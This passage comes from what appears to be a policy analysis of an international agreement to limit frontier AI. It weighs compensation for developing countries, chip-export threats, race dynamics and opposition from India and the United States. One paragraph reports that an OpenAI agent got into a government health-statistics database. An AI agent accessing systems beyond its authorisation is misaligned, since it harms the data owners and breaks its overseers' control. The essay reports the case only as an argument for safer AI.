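A developing country's alternative to accepting limits depends mostly on China. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. If the United States and its allies adopted limits without China, a developing country could stay out and download Chinese models that kept improving. In the $500 billion economy, a permanent delay of seven months would cost about $1.5 billion a year under the 0.5-point assumption, compared with the $25 billion the country would lose in the tenth year of a worldwide slowdown. The country would therefore have little reason to accept strict limits, and the limits would not reduce the danger much.

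If China joined too, non-members could keep using and adapting the models developers had already released, but would have no obvious supplier of much better ones.

Chinese membership would also make the threat of exclusion much stronger, because China is the only likely large-scale alternative to chips from the United States and its allies. If members including China refused to sell chips to outsiders, the outsiders' data centres would gradually decline as their chips broke or fell behind newer ones. A country with no data centres of its own would lose little unless members also stopped renting it computing power.

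A threat to withhold chips from countries outside the agreement is more credible than a threat to ban trade over greenhouse gases. Members would lose some sales, but they would prevent outsiders from building the models that members had agreed not to build. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible for much the same reason. Smuggling would weaken the chip ban, especially if the ban raised the price outsiders were willing to pay.

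The threat could also damage support for the agreement. Holding countries back through restrictions is what Dar warned about, and a country that signed only to keep its chip supply would have reason to help its companies avoid the rules. Offering members reserved computing power and a vote on how the agreement works would partly address the complaint, though it would not give them the right to build frontier AI.

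### Finding the money

Some benefit-sharing proposals depend on profits that limits might prevent. A company bound by the Windfall Clause, for example, would owe nothing if limits on new models kept its profits below the threshold, even though developing countries would then be asking for compensation. Such a promise can share the gains from unrestricted AI but is poor compensation for restricting it.

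Limits would not necessarily make AI companies poorer at first. A company that had planned to spend $20 billion on training larger models could keep the money and continue selling its existing models. As other developers caught up with the frozen frontier, competition would probably lower prices, which would reduce the companies' profits but help users in poorer countries. How far other developers could catch up would depend on the terms of the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' limits, for example, they could not start the large training runs that the leaders had completed, and the restrictions on AI research would stop them from making up the difference with more efficient training methods.

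Computing power might be a better form of compensation than a share of profits. If a ban on large training runs left a fifth of a company's chips idle, the company could use them to run existing models for hospitals and schools abroad. The main extra costs would be electricity and staff. Spare computing power, unlike profits, would be greatest when the limits were strict.

Computing power alone would not replace lost growth where people lack internet connections. An economy of $2 trillion, roughly the size of sub-Saharan Africa's, would lose $80 billion in year ten if it missed the IMF's full 4 per cent gain. That is more than half the climate finance that rich countries reported for the whole developing world in 2024. The UN's proposed AI fund has a total target of $3 billion. Contributors would have to find new public money while most were cutting aid.

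### Would a country far ahead keep paying?

A leading country has a reason to keep paying other countries as long as it needs their restraint. Suppose it pays them 2 units a year and would lose 3 units a year if they resumed frontier development, so it is better off paying. If it gets so far ahead that their programmes would lose it only 1 unit a year, it would do better to end the payments.

In Finke's scenario, no member has the technical means to shut down another's AI development. Powerful countries' main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. He thinks reputation would be especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gained from trading with each other, but he is unsure whether they would. A country whose AI could do most of the work it now buys from abroad would have less need for a good reputation.

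The limits would help keep the promise credible while they lasted by stopping the leader from pulling far ahead. The promise would become less credible if the leader cheated successfully, or when the limits expired and it could use its larger stock of chips. Promises to share the enormous profits that might follow the limits are therefore the least reliable part of any offer. No institution could make a dominant AI power honour them, even one that had signed in good faith.

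Developing countries would do better to ask for benefits while the limits are in force, including some that the payer cannot take back. Even a payer that was not dominant could change its mind after an election, as American governments did with North Korea and Iran. A power line or a trained engineer remains useful after an agreement collapses. The payers, however, would want to be able to withdraw part of the package.

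### Sharing that starts a race

Some kinds of compensation could increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a leading state and a lagging one competing over a risky technology. In the model, sharing technology with the lagging state can draw it into a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Winning the race is worth 100 to the lagging state, and competing costs it 10. At first it is so far behind that its chance of winning is 5 per cent. Its expected gain is 5, less than the cost, so it stays out. Then the leader shares some technology as a reward for cooperation, which raises the chance to 25 per cent. The expected gain is now 25, more than the cost, so the lagging state enters the race.

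The leader now has a rival close behind. It might have spent a year testing its next system, but it could lose the race if it waits that long, so it shortens the tests. The lagging state has the same reason to hurry. If this raises the chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, both states may be worse off than if the leader had shared nothing, and so may every country outside the race.

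A state that is far behind in AI but determined to compete may skip safety work to make up time. Sharing technology with it could reduce that pressure by bringing it closer to the leader. Whether a transfer is dangerous therefore depends partly on the recipient's intentions, which it may hide.

Technology shared as compensation could help a country develop frontier AI itself. This is hardly a risk with Barbados, which could not compete with any plausible amount of help, but it could be one with India, or any country with enough money and electricity to host a large project. Safety methods and tools for particular jobs, such as reading X-rays, would be less risky to share than chips or training methods. A general-purpose model is harder to classify, since a government can use it to run a tax office and its engineers can use it to help build the next model. An agreement could reduce the risk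 by requiring inspections of large training runs. Shared technology would still make a country more able to compete, but the country would have no legal opportunity to do so.

### The case that a deal could work

Most developing countries would have almost no frontier AI development to shut down. They have asked for access, training and a place in the negotiations, which would cost far less than the reactors and fighter aircraft that governments have offered in exchange for nuclear restraint. Pakistan has said it takes calls to pace frontier AI development seriously, but it objected to a few countries controlling the pace. Negotiators could meet much of that objection by giving other members real votes.

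Governments outside the leading countries have their own reasons to want safer AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A poorer country with weaker security could suffer a similar intrusion without earning anything from the company responsible. V is therefore not zero for these countries, although each is still tempted, as usual, to leave the restraint to others.

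Compensation for a short limit could also be affordable. If the limits lasted three years and removed a quarter of the growth that the IMF expects from AI, and the region caught up over the following three, the $2 trillion economy in the earlier example would lose $18 billion in all, or about $3.6 billion a year over the five years in which there is a loss. Rich countries could pay that, providing part of it as computing power that the limits had left idle and part as electricity and internet connections that the region would need anyway.

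If the United States and China both joined, non-members would have no source of better models and few advanced chips. That, along with a modest payment and a vote, would probably be enough for most governments to accept the limits. They could receive the benefits each year while the leading countries still wanted their cooperation, so they would not need to trust a promise about the distant future.

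### The case that it could not

The countries whose consent matters most may want what the agreement would restrict. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that countries should choose which models to develop and deploy instead of following a single path (IANS, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*, 2026). Cheap access to someone else's AI would not satisfy that demand. India stayed out of the NPT to have its own nuclear weapons and eventually obtained nuclear trade anyway, so its government has reason to expect better terms if it waits. Offering India advanced chips or training methods could make it a stronger competitor.

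The United States, the most important supplier and probably the largest payer, also opposes the kind of body that could run the deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to Dunya News. The United States and China have made a narrow agreement on AI incidents, which shows that they can negotiate. But sharing information about accidents is much easier than stopping their own companies and paying other countries to accept the limits.

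Developing countries may distrust an offer of compensation because of how similar offers turned out. Rich countries delivered their promised $100 billion in climate finance two years late and largely as loans, and suppliers tightened the terms of nuclear trade after most countries had joined the NPT. Under an AI agreement, governments would accept another limit in return for money, and nobody can calculate how much they should receive. Governments that expect AI to transform their economies will find almost any realistic sum too small. Those that expect little from it may accept the payment, but they probably weren't going to build frontier AI anyway.

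Timing makes this harder. The UN is due to hold its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped to create the Dialogue while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments could not review its powers until 2027 or 2028. By then a seven-month lead could have grown much larger. It could also have been lost, and a country that had agreed to wait would then be bargaining with a different leader from the one it had expected.

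The objection about India is the hardest to answer with money, but a well-chosen limit might postpone the conflict. A limit far above what Indian developers now train would leave them free to build models for their own languages and industries for some years. The Indian government would also accept the limit more readily if it bound American and Chinese companies equally and if India had a seat on the council that could change it. Giving India that seat would require the United States and China to share control over their own AI development with a country that is still behind them, which neither has offered to do.
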